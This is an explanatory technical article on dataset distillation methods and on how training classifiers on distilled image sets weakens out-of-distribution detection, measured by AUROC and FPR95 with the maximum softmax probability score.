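# Out-of-distribution detection in models trained on distilled datasets

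## What are dataset distillation and out-of-distribution detection?

Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, is a machine-learning technique that replaces a large training set with a very small synthetic one. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images. The goal is for a neural network trained only on these images to classify real photographs about as well as one trained on the full set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned, so that the system using the classifier can reject them instead of acting on a wrong label.

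Researchers have mostly studied dataset distillation and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separately. Distillation papers report accuracy on the known classes, and OOD papers usually start from a network trained on all the data. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, and say they were the first to do so. In their opening illustration, a classifier trained on a distilled set labels pictures of a bubbly texture as cats, with high confidence. Most of the direct evidence on how distillation affects the rejection of OOD inputs comes from their study, and its results are hard to interpret without some background on both topics.

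### Learning a training set

In ordinary training the images stay fixed and the algorithm changes the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, turned this round: they optimised the training images and let the weights follow from them. Written out, it is a problem with two levels:

$$\mathcal{S}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{S}}\; L^{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta^{\mathcal{S}}\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^{\mathcal{S}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta)$$

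Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the real training set, $\mathcal{S}$ is the synthetic one, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The right-hand part is the inner level, which trains a network on the synthetic images to minimize its loss on them. The left-hand part is the outer level, which measures that network's loss on the real images and changes the synthetic images to lower it.

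Changing the synthetic images is the difficult step. To know whether making one pixel slightly brighter would help, the algorithm has to work out how that would change the trained network's loss on real data. The pixel affects that loss only through the training run, so the algorithm must differentiate backwards through every training step, which practitioners call unrolling. *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) argues that unrolling is too computationally demanding for large networks or many training steps.

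Wang and colleagues initially reduced the computation by limiting the inner level to a single step of gradient descent, $\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla L^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_0)$, with a learned step size $\eta$. They adjusted the images so that the network performed well after this step. Using a few such steps, they compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten, one per digit. A small network trained on those ten images reached 94% accuracy, compared with 99% when trained on the full set.

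That result depended on the network always starting from the same initial weights. The images had partly encoded those weights, and they often looked like random noise. When the starting weights were random and unknown, 100 synthetic images got the network to about 80%. Linear regression with $D$ input features and one gradient step shows why random starting weights make the task harder. To reach the right answer from any starting weights, the step must cancel their effect, which is possible only with at least $D$ synthetic examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even a linear model on such images would need at least 3,072 examples. Practical methods aim only for images that work well on average across many random starting weights drawn from one distribution.

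The size of a distilled dataset is usually measured in images per class (IPC). CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on), or 5,000 per class. At IPC=10, distillation produces ten synthetic images per class, 100 in all, which is 0.2% of the original number. Each pass over the training data therefore uses 500 times fewer images. This helps most when training many networks on the same data, for instance to search for a good network design.

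These images don't have to be realistic, which separates distillation from coreset selection, an older practice that picks a subset of the real images. Wang and colleagues state that the synthetic examples need not come from the true data distribution. The only requirement is that training on them produces a good classifier.

Dataset distillation is easily confused with knowledge distillation, which is older and better known. Knowledge distillation compresses a model by training a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" network, usually on an ordinary dataset. Dataset distillation compresses the data instead. The survey *Data Distillation* (Sachdeva and McAuley, 2023) treats the two as independent procedures that can be combined, and some large-scale methods do this by labelling the synthetic images with a teacher's class probabilities.

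### Three ways to avoid the full problem

Most later methods avoid solving the two-level problem directly. They choose a quantity that is easier to compute, calculate it for both the real and the synthetic data, and adjust the synthetic images until the two values match.

The quantity in gradient matching is the gradient, the direction in which a training step would move the weights. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that two networks with similar weights will behave similarly, and that two networks which start together and take similar steps will end up with similar weights. So it should be enough to make the steps agree:

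$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta L^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta L^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

$D$ measures the difference in direction between the two gradients. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, calculated separately for each output unit of each layer and summed. The method, called dataset condensation (DC), starts with a randomly initialized network. For each class, it takes a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic images, computes the gradient for each batch, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer. After doing this for every class, it trains the network briefly on the updated synthetic set and repeats the matching with the new weights. After enough of these rounds, it replaces the network with a new random one so that the images don't become fitted to one starting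 point. DC never differentiates back through earlier training steps.

A year later, *Dataset Condensation with Differentiable Siamese Augmentation* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021) introduced DSA, an improvement built on the same formula. Augmentation means randomly cropping, flipping, rotating or recolouring training images, a standard way to get more out of limited data. Augmenting synthetic images after distillation gained almost nothing, because the images had not been optimised for it. DSA therefore augments during distillation, and applies the same random transformation to the real and synthetic batches at each iteration. If the crops were independent, each region of a synthetic image would have to match gradients from a different part of the real images every time, and would drift towards a blurred average.

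Gradient matching compares one step at a time, though, and whoever uses the distilled set will train on it for many steps. Small mismatches can add up. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, compared longer stretches instead. Their method, MTT, first trains a collection of networks on the real data and saves each one's weights as it goes. These records are the expert trajectories. Distillation then picks a saved point $\theta^{*}_{t}$, starts a student network there, trains it for $N$ steps on synthetic images, and compares the result with where the expert had got to after a much larger number of steps, $M$:

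$$L_{\text{MTT}}=\frac{\lVert\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^{*}_{t}-\theta^{*}_{t+M}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the squared distance the expert's weights moved. The ratio is 1 if the student has not moved and 0 if it lands exactly on the expert's later weights. Dividing by this squared distance keeps the signal usable late in training, when the expert's weights barely change.

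MTT brings unrolling back, because the pixels influence $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ through all $N$ student steps. *Scaling Up Dataset Distillation to ImageNet-1K with Constant Memory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that unrolling 30 steps on CIFAR-10 at IPC=50 took 47 GB of graphics memory, and gives this as the reason MTT could not reach larger datasets. Their version, TESLA, expands the squared distance in the numerator. The student's total movement is a sum of gradients, one per batch, so the method can run all the steps once, keep only that sum, and then revisit the batches one at a time to compute each one's effect on the loss, discarding the intermediate results after each batch. Memory therefore stops growing with the number of steps. Cui and colleagues describe the result as exact and report the same accuracy as MTT. However, the weights at a later step also depend on the images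 used at earlier steps, and their gradient formula has no term for that, so "exact" looks a little strong. The memory saving let them distil ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and roughly 1.3 million images, at up to 50 images per class on a single graphics processor. FRePo, which had the best previous results on ImageNet-1K at one and two images per class, had not gone beyond two.

Distribution matching drops training from the process altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass real and synthetic images of the same class through a network $\psi$ that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and they match the averages:

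$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left[\sum_{c}\Big\lVert \operatorname{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{T}_c}\psi(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{s\in\mathcal{S}_c}\psi(s)\Big\rVert^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the classes $c$. $\psi$ needs no training. The method, DM, draws a new random network at each iteration, and this worked about as well as using trained ones. DM is related to gradient matching. For a batch from one class, the gradient at the network's last layer is a weighted average of features, with more weight on the images the network currently gets wrong. DM weights every image equally, so it loses this emphasis on hard images but runs faster. DSA needed 15 hours of processor time to learn 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, as much as training six networks on the complete dataset, and DM was about 45 times quicker.

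The CIFAR-10 accuracies below give a sense of how much distillation helps. The figures for random selection and DC come from Zhao and colleagues, those for DSA from the comparison compiled by Sachdeva and McAuley, and those for MTT from Cazenavette and colleagues. All use the same kind of small convolutional network, which reaches 84.8% when trained on the full 50,000 images.

| IPC | Images in total | Share of original | Random real images | DC | DSA | MTT |
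|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02% | 14.4% | 28.3% | 28.8% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% | 26.0% | 44.9% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| 50 | 500 | 1% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 60.6% | 71.6% |

DM reached 48.9% at IPC=10 and 63.0% at IPC=50, behind DSA at the smaller size and ahead of it at the larger. So "about as well as the full data" describes the goal, since at IPC=10 even MTT is almost 20 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than training on the full data. Still, training on 100 distilled images gives much higher accuracy than training on 100 randomly chosen real images, and higher accuracy than training on 500.

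*The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) surveys newer generative methods and methods that split the two-level problem into separate stages, mostly developed to handle ImageNet-sized data. But the three matching families still show most clearly what distillation optimises. Their formulas above use only images of the known classes, compared class by class or through a network learning to tell those classes apart. This report uses "ordinary distillation" to mean distillation whose objective concerns only classification of the known classes.

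### Rejecting an input

A standard image classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the input is. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability and has no option for "none of the above". Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, about 67%, 24% and 9%.

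*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2024) gives a medical example of why this matters. A model trained on lung data from before 2020 has no class for COVID-19. Given a COVID-19 patient's scan, it will return one of the diseases in its training set, perhaps with a high probability, and a doctor who relies on it may treat the wrong illness. High accuracy on the training diseases doesn't prevent this error, because COVID-19 isn't one of them. A model that could reject the scan would pass it to the doctor with a warning that no known diagnosis fits.

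To reject anything, a system needs two additions: a detection score, which is a number computed from the network for each input, and a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold get a label, and the rest go to a human or trigger some safe default. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, the probability of the top class:

$$S(x)=\max_{c}\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

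where $z_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$. It comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". MSP requires no extra training and works on any softmax classifier, and other scores, calculated from the logits or from the network's internal features, are usually judged against it.

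Softmax probabilities can be high even on nonsense inputs. The 2016 paper reports the average top-class probability on misclassified and OOD images to show that this number alone is a misleading guide to confidence. MSP is still useful because of how it orders images. If OOD images tend to score 0.85 and familiar ones tend to score 0.97, then 0.85 is a poor measure of confidence, but a threshold of 0.9 still separates the two groups fairly well. Rejection becomes unreliable when the two sets of scores overlap.

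Nearly every paper reports two measures of that overlap. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose four in-distribution images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD images score 0.85, 0.65, 0.5 and 0.4. The image at 0.9 scores higher than all four OOD images, those at 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than two. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Perfect separation would give 100%, and a score unrelated to whether an input is in-distribution would give 50%.

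FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Lower is better, and a useless score gives 95%, not 50%. With only four in-distribution images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold in the example must be 0.6. Two of the four OOD images, at 0.85 and 0.65, also pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

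The same change can affect AUROC and FPR95 differently. If the lowest-scoring in-distribution image in the example scored 0.45 instead of 0.6, it would outscore only one OOD image, so the number of correctly ranked pairs would fall from 12 to 11 and AUROC from 75% to 69%. But the threshold would have to drop to 0.45 to accept that image, so three OOD images would pass and FPR95 would rise from 50% to 75%. AUROC averages over all pairs, while FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring in-distribution images. A classifier that is unsure about some of its own classes, as one trained on 100 images may well be, can therefore have a tolerable AUROC and a poor FPR95.

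### Unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar conditions

Some OOD inputs are harder to reject than others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a house number is far OOD because it shows no known class and differs from the training images in colour, texture and layout. A photograph of a fox is near OOD. Foxes are not among the ten classes, but the picture has the same general look as the training photographs, and a fox resembles a dog, which is one of the classes. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, which introduces new classes, and far-OOD data as also having a covariate shift, which changes the appearance of the images through lighting, style or quality. Other definitions, such as that of Zhu and colleagues, put more weight on similarity of meaning, and under any definition the boundary is a matter of degree.

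Covariate shift also occurs without any new class. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier may be given a photo of a dog in fog. The photo is unlike the training data, but "dog" is still the right answer, and rejecting the photo would be a mistake. Handling such cases correctly is called OOD generalisation, and researchers test it by measuring accuracy under changed conditions. OOD detection concerns inputs from new classes, such as a fox, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same distinction, saying that a model should generalise when the classes stay the same and make no prediction when new classes appear. The similar names cause a good deal of confusion, but a finding about one does not carry over to the other. A classifier trained on a distilled set could recognise dogs in fog and still label every fox as a dog.

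*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors rely heavily on covariate shift even though they are meant to detect semantic shift. This works very well on far-OOD images because their appearance also differs from that of the training data, and a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics was nearly perfect at detecting covariate shift. The same detectors did much worse on near-OOD images, particularly when the test also included known classes with an altered appearance, which they tended to reject as out-of-distribution. A good result against house numbers or textures may therefore reflect little more than sensitivity to image style, so a study's average is hard to interpret without knowing which outlier datasets it used.

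Testing how well a network trained on distilled data rejects out-of-distribution inputs requires only a small addition to the usual procedure. A researcher can distil CIFAR-10 at some IPC, train a fresh network on the result, and measure its accuracy on the real test images. The researcher then gives the same network images from other datasets, computes a score such as MSP for every input, and calculates AUROC and FPR95. These results need to be compared with those of a full-data model, a network of the same kind trained on all 50,000 images. Softmax classifiers are imperfect at rejection even when trained on the full data, so only the difference between the two models can be attributed to distillation.

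## How much of the ability to reject unfamiliar inputs is lost?

Ma and colleagues made this comparison on seven image datasets. MNIST and SVHN contain digits, which in SVHN are house numbers photographed from the street. CIFAR-100, like CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs, but it divides them among 100 classes. The other three datasets are ten-class subsets of ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. ImageNette and ImageFruit already existed, and Ma and colleagues made ImageMisc by drawing ten classes at random, including sharks and red wine.

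The study's main purpose was to test a method that distils outliers along with the known classes. This section uses only the results for the baseline, ordinary distillation.

### How the comparison worked

The classifier throughout was a small convolutional network, called a ConvNet, with three convolutional layers (five for the ImageNet subsets). The detection score was MSP. For the digit sets Ma and colleagues distilled ten images per class with DSA. For the two CIFAR sets they used both DSA and TESLA at IPC=10, and they repeated CIFAR-10 at IPC=1 and IPC=50. The ImageNet subsets got one image per class, so ten synthetic images stood in for the whole dataset. (The main text says they distilled these subsets with MTT and the appendix says DSA.)

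In each setting, they ran the distillation three times, trained five networks on each distilled set and reported the average of the 15 results. They give no standard deviations, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

The outliers came from other image collections, resized to match the training images. The CIFAR networks were tested on five: Texture (close-ups of surfaces), Places365, LSUN and iSUN (scenes), and Tiny ImageNet (shrunken photographs of animals and objects). The SVHN networks were tested on the same five plus CIFAR-10. The MNIST outliers included two greyscale sets that look more like MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and notMNIST (letters). For the ImageNet subsets, the outliers were Texture and four collections of larger photographs. Most of these are far-OOD tests. CIFAR-100, which contains foxes, would be a harder, near-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 classifier,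 but it wasn't included.

### Losses on real images

Rejection got worse on every dataset. The table shows averages over the real outlier collections and excludes some tests on random noise, which are discussed later. The CIFAR rows are for DSA.

| Dataset | IPC | AUROC, full data | AUROC, distilled | FPR95, full data | FPR95, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.32 | 95.70 | 1.84 | 25.71 |
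| SVHN | 10 | 96.61 | 84.13 | 22.50 | 70.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.95 | 64.06 | 77.24 | 89.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 66.71 | 58.53 | 90.53 | 92.61 |
| ImageNette | 1 | 82.91 | 59.52 | 77.42 | 92.66 |
| ImageMisc | 1 | 83.19 | 58.88 | 76.88 | 93.05 |
| ImageFruit | 1 | 67.74 | 51.18 | 89.69 | 94.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained on the full dataset scored a real test image higher than an outlier in about 80 of every 100 pairs, which is an AUROC of about 80. For the model trained on 100 distilled images, that fell to 64. On ImageFruit, the model trained on distilled data did barely better than guessing overall, and its AUROC was slightly below the chance level of 50 on two of the five outlier collections.

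FPR95 shows more clearly what the loss would mean for someone using the classifier. The full-data SVHN model rejected more than three quarters of the outliers while accepting 95% of real house numbers. The distilled version rejected fewer than a third, which is arguably the worst practical loss in the table because the model now accepts most outliers. On MNIST, the share of outliers accepted rose about fourteenfold, to 26%. The look-alike sets had the highest rates, with 41% of the clothing images and 36% of the letters accepted, compared with 12% of the textures.

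The MNIST results don't show whether distillation particularly weakens the rejection of near outliers, because Ma and colleagues publish only averages for the full-data models. The full-data model may also have been worse at rejecting clothing and letters than at rejecting textures.

Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 look different because the full-data models had less ability to reject outliers to begin with. Even when trained on all 50,000 images, the ConvNet accepted 77% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100 at the 95% threshold, where an uninformative score would accept 95%. Neither model is good enough to deploy as a filter. The same ConvNet reached an AUROC of 93.21 on CIFAR-10 when its full-data training also included example outliers, so the architecture doesn't explain the poor results. "Full-data model" here means a network with ordinary training and the simplest score, and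 a stronger reference would make the loss from distillation look larger.

The choice of training recipe matters for larger networks too. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. OOD detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training recipes raised accuracy above the baseline. None of these models were trained on distilled data, but the results show that accuracy does not reliably indicate how well a model rejects unfamiliar inputs, even with a fixed architecture and the full dataset.

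### Does rejection lose more than accuracy?

Distillation also costs accuracy, so a fall in AUROC doesn't by itself show that rejection suffers especially badly. The two measures are hard to compare directly because they have different floors. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, but only 10% accuracy on ten classes. One way round this is to ask what share of the full-data model's above-chance performance survives, which will be called retention:

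$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{distilled}-\text{chance}}{\text{full data}-\text{chance}}$$

For CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, rejection keeps (64.06 − 50)/(79.95 − 50), or 47%, of its above-chance performance. Accuracy fell from 85.72% to 51.74%, so it keeps (51.74 − 10)/(85.72 − 10), or 55%. Retention isn't a standard measure, and Ma and colleagues don't use it. The percentages below were calculated for this reference from their published averages.

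| Dataset | IPC | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy retention | Rejection retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.69 | 97.91 | 98% | 93% |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.88 | 79.52 | 81% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 85.72 | 29.07 | 25% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.72 | 51.74 | 55% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 85.72 | 60.55 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNette | 1 | 85.80 | 47.88 | 50% | 29% |
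| ImageMisc | 1 | 87.60 | 43.88 | 44% | 27% |
| ImageFruit | 1 | 64.20 | 28.16 | 34% | 7% |

Rejection retention is lower in every row. It is 51% for CIFAR-100, but Ma and colleagues show the distilled accuracy only in a bar chart, so there is no exact figure to compare it with.

The evidence for this pattern is stronger on the ImageNet subsets than on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subsets the gap is wide, between 17 and 27 percentage points, and it is visible without any formula. The ImageFruit classifier was nearly three times as accurate as random guessing, yet its confidence was almost useless for spotting outliers. For CIFAR-10 at IPC=10 the gap is small. An AUROC of about 66.5 instead of 64.06 would have closed it, and without standard deviations it's hard to rule out that some of those 2.5 points are noise.

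The digit sets are even weaker evidence, because the result depends on how the losses are measured. In relative terms, rejection and accuracy suffered about equally. On MNIST, distillation raised the share of misclassified images from 0.31% to 2.09%, nearly sevenfold, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs (100 minus AUROC) from 0.68% to 4.30%, about sixfold. On SVHN, both error rates rose roughly fivefold.

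Retention is also unstable when the full-data model is a poor detector, because the denominator is small. On ImageFruit, one point of AUROC changes retention by almost six percentage points. The result depends on how rejection is measured, too. Using FPR95 in the formula, with 95% as the chance level, lowers SVHN's rejection retention from 73% to 34%. Models with equal retention may not be equally useful, since half of a mediocre detector's advantage over guessing may be too small to matter in practice.

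### Larger distilled sets

Adding images raises AUROC, but the gains shrink as the set grows. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 54.91 with one image per class, 64.06 with ten and 66.08 with fifty. Going from ten to fifty added two points of AUROC and almost nine points of accuracy, and the gap between AUROC retention and accuracy retention widened from 8 to 13 percentage points. In another test, Ma and colleagues doubled the set from 100 images to 200, which raised AUROC by about 1.2 points.

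The same study charts the MSP scores of a network trained at IPC=50. Its FPR95 was 91.62%, meaning that more than nine in ten outliers were accepted as familiar. The chart doesn't name its outlier dataset, so comparing this figure with the 89.72% average at IPC=10 doesn't show that more images made detection worse.

Ma and colleagues report no network trained on a random selection of real images as small as the distilled sets. Their full-data models saw 500 times as many CIFAR-10 images as those trained at IPC=10, so the fall from 79.95 to 64.06 combines any effect of distillation itself with the effect of having very few images. These results therefore don't show whether a hundred real photographs would give better or worse rejection than a hundred distilled ones.

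### Random noise

Ma and colleagues also tested the CIFAR networks on images of pure noise, with each pixel value drawn at random from either a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or a uniform distribution. Noise ought to be easy to reject because it looks nothing like a photograph. These are the AUROC values at IPC=10:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, DSA | CIFAR-10, TESLA | CIFAR-100, DSA | CIFAR-100, TESLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
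| Average of five real collections | 64.06 | 64.69 | 58.53 | 55.63 |
| Gaussian noise | 83.82 | 38.40 | 36.77 | 35.87 |
| Uniform noise | 83.66 | 37.48 | 36.22 | 35.55 |

On CIFAR-10, DSA and TESLA nearly tie against real outliers. Against noise, DSA has its best result, while TESLA's AUROC falls to 38.40. An AUROC below 50 means the network tends to be more confident on noise than on real test images. At 38.40, the noise image gets the higher score in about 62 of every 100 pairs of one noise image and one real image. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real CIFAR-10 images, 99.58% of the Gaussian noise images passed, more than the 95% that would pass if the filter accepted images at random.

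DSA's good result didn't hold on CIFAR-100, where both DSA and TESLA failed on noise. Both also scored below 50 on Texture (47.30 for DSA and 46.42 for TESLA), so the problem extends beyond artificial inputs.

With the TESLA network, a single threshold on MSP can't handle both Gaussian noise and real outliers. Rejecting the inputs with the highest confidence instead of the lowest would raise the AUROC on Gaussian noise to 61.60, but lower the average on real outliers to about 35.

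The noise results also distort some of the study's averages. The bottom row of the detailed CIFAR tables averages all seven outlier sets, including noise, and on CIFAR-10 it gives 69.68 for DSA and 57.05 for TESLA. DSA's lead of nearly 13 points comes entirely from noise, and TESLA is slightly ahead on the real collections.

Ma and colleagues didn't report noise results for the full-data models, so it's unclear whether distillation created the failure or a ConvNet trained on all the photographs would have it too. Still, the choice of distilled set mattered on CIFAR-10. Two sets of 100 images, made from the same photographs and used to train the same kind of network, led to similar rejection of photographs but opposite behaviour on noise. Testing the TESLA network only on photographs would not have revealed its failure on noise.

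### Evidence from other studies

As of December 2026, no other study appears to have published AUROC or FPR95 for image classifiers trained on ordinary distilled sets. Liu and Du's 2025 survey of the field has one paragraph on out-of-distribution data, which describes one method, by Ma and colleagues.

Several papers could be mistaken for studies of OOD detection. *Bayesian Pseudo-Coresets via Contrastive Divergence* (2023) reports results on an "out of distribution" dataset, but that dataset is CIFAR10-C, which is made of CIFAR-10 photographs with blur and other corruptions added, so the results measure OOD generalisation. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026) likewise aims to keep distilled sets useful when the test data differ from the training data, and does not test whether a classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs.

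*Rethinking Data Distillation* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) is more directly relevant. It studies calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right, but also shows a network trained on distilled CIFAR-10 struggling to tell a CIFAR-10 image from an SVHN one. This is consistent with the results above, but the paper only illustrates the problem with a chart of class probabilities and gives no failure rate.

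The closest thing to an independent test involves graphs, which are networks of linked items, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Graph condensation shrinks a graph much as dataset distillation shrinks a set of images. In *Graph Condensation for Open-World Graph Learning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) condensed graphs that grew and gained new classes over time. They trained classifiers on the condensed graphs and had them label an item "unknown class" whenever the top softmax probability fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 10% of the validation items, all from known classes, were labelled unknown.

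Averaged over the later stages of each graph, classifiers trained on the whole graph scored 48.91% on Yelp, 71.82% on Taobao, 44.63% on Flickr and 74.44% on Coauthor. Those trained on graphs condensed with GCond, a standard gradient-matching method, scored 42.89%, 68.15%, 35.65% and 69.31% at the stronger of the two compression levels tested, a loss of between 4 and 9 points. Each score is a single accuracy covering old and new classes together, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from failing to recognise new classes. Gao and colleagues also compared accuracy on the final version of each graph, where no further classes appear, and GCond lost between 5 and 8 points there. The two sets of losses are similar, although one might expect the first to be clearly larger if condensation damaged rejection much more than classification. But the two tests average over different stages, and if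 new-class items were few, a classifier could lose its ability to reject them while the combined score barely changed.

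## Why can a distilled set keep accuracy and lose rejection?

There are four plausible explanations for these losses. Ordinary distillation does not optimise for rejection. Networks trained on distilled sets may be overconfident. Distilled sets may contain mainly the information that a network learns early in training. Rejection may also have dropped only because accuracy did. More than one of these explanations could be true, and no published experiment separates them. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured something other than rejection.

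### An objective without outliers

The outer level of the distillation problem measures loss on the real training set $\mathcal{T}$, which contains only images of known classes. Ma and colleagues define the general aim as choosing the synthetic set $\mathcal{S}$ that maximises $I(\mathcal{T};\mathcal{S}\mid\tau)$, the information the two sets share given a task $\tau$. In the earlier methods they review, $\tau$ is classification of the known classes. A distilled set can be optimal for that task regardless of how the resulting network responds to images of anything else.

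A toy example shows how much this leaves open. Let each input be a single number $x$, with class A covering −2 to −1 and class B covering 1 to 2. With two classes, softmax depends only on the gap $g(x)$ between the logit for B and the logit for A, and the probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Here are two possible classifiers:

$$g_1(x)=3x\qquad\qquad g_2(x)=\begin{cases}3x & |x|\le 2\\ \operatorname{sign}(x)\,(12-3|x|) & 2<|x|\le 4\\ 0 & |x|>4\end{cases}$$

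The two functions are identical on both classes. Each classifier labels every input correctly, with 95% confidence at $x=\pm1$ and 99.8% at $x=\pm2$. Accuracy, cross-entropy and any other quantity computed from their outputs on the known classes are therefore the same for both.

For outliers near $x=10$, the first classifier has a gap of 30, so its confidence is almost 100%. That is higher than for any member of either class, so its AUROC with MSP is 0%. The second classifier has a gap of zero there and a confidence of 50%, which is lower than for any member of either class, so its AUROC is 100%. A small neural network can compute either function exactly, because both are made of straight segments. More data from classes A and B wouldn't help to choose between them.

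However, cross-entropy training on the full set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs has no term for outliers either, and the resulting model still had an AUROC of about 80%. Its ability to reject outliers must be a by-product of the images and of how gradient descent fits them. The lack of an outlier term allows distillation to lose this ability, but doesn't explain why it does.

Trajectory matching compares the student's weights with the expert's instead of comparing their outputs. If the weights matched exactly, the two networks would respond identically to every input, including outliers. In practice the match is imperfect, and the squared distance counts equal errors in any two weights equally, even if one error hardly affects outputs on known images but greatly affects those on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who uses the distilled set also starts from new random weights, not the expert's saved ones.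 These differences may explain why a network trained on a TESLA set ended up more confident on noise than on photographs, but nobody has checked.

Newer methods still get their feedback from the known classes. *DDEL* (2026), for instance, trains an ensemble of networks on a distilled set, then uses their losses and disagreement on the source data to revise the set. Disagreement within an ensemble is a common measure of uncertainty, but measuring it on the source data does not constrain behaviour on other data.

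### Overconfidence

MSP rejects only inputs on which the network has low confidence, so it works poorly when the network is highly confident about everything. *Rethinking Data Distillation*, the calibration study by Zhu and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of confidence in networks trained on distilled data.

Zhu and colleagues compared networks by their maximum logit, the largest logit a network gives each image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a distilled set produced maximum logits that were higher on average and less spread out than those of a network trained on the full dataset. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. They infer that a network trained on distilled data struggles to separate easy inputs from hard ones, including OOD inputs. They illustrate this with the chart mentioned earlier, which compares a CIFAR-10 image with an SVHN image. A second panel shows lower probabilities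 for the SVHN image after they apply their masking technique. They leave a proper study of OOD detection to future work.

The bunching is weaker evidence about rejection than it looks, because rejection depends on how much known images and outliers overlap, and the histogram of maximum logits has no separate curve for outliers. The score would separate the two groups perfectly if known images had maximum logits between 14 and 15 and outliers had them between 12 and 13, even though that range is narrow, but it would be useless if both groups were spread evenly from 5 to 25. The size of the logits doesn't show how well the model rejects outliers either, since softmax depends only on the differences between them.

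A more direct measure of overconfidence is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a network's confidence with how often it is right. To compute it, one sorts the test images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

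Suppose a network's predictions fall into two confidence bins. The first bin has 60 images, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%. The second has 40 images, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8%. An ECE of zero would mean that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

An appendix to the first preprint by Zhu and colleagues gives the ECE of full-data networks, which allows a comparison with their results for MTT. These are percentages before any correction:

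| Dataset | Full data | Distilled with MTT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.50 | 4.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.05 | 5.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.26 | 15.78 |
| ImageNette | 10.90 | 8.68 |

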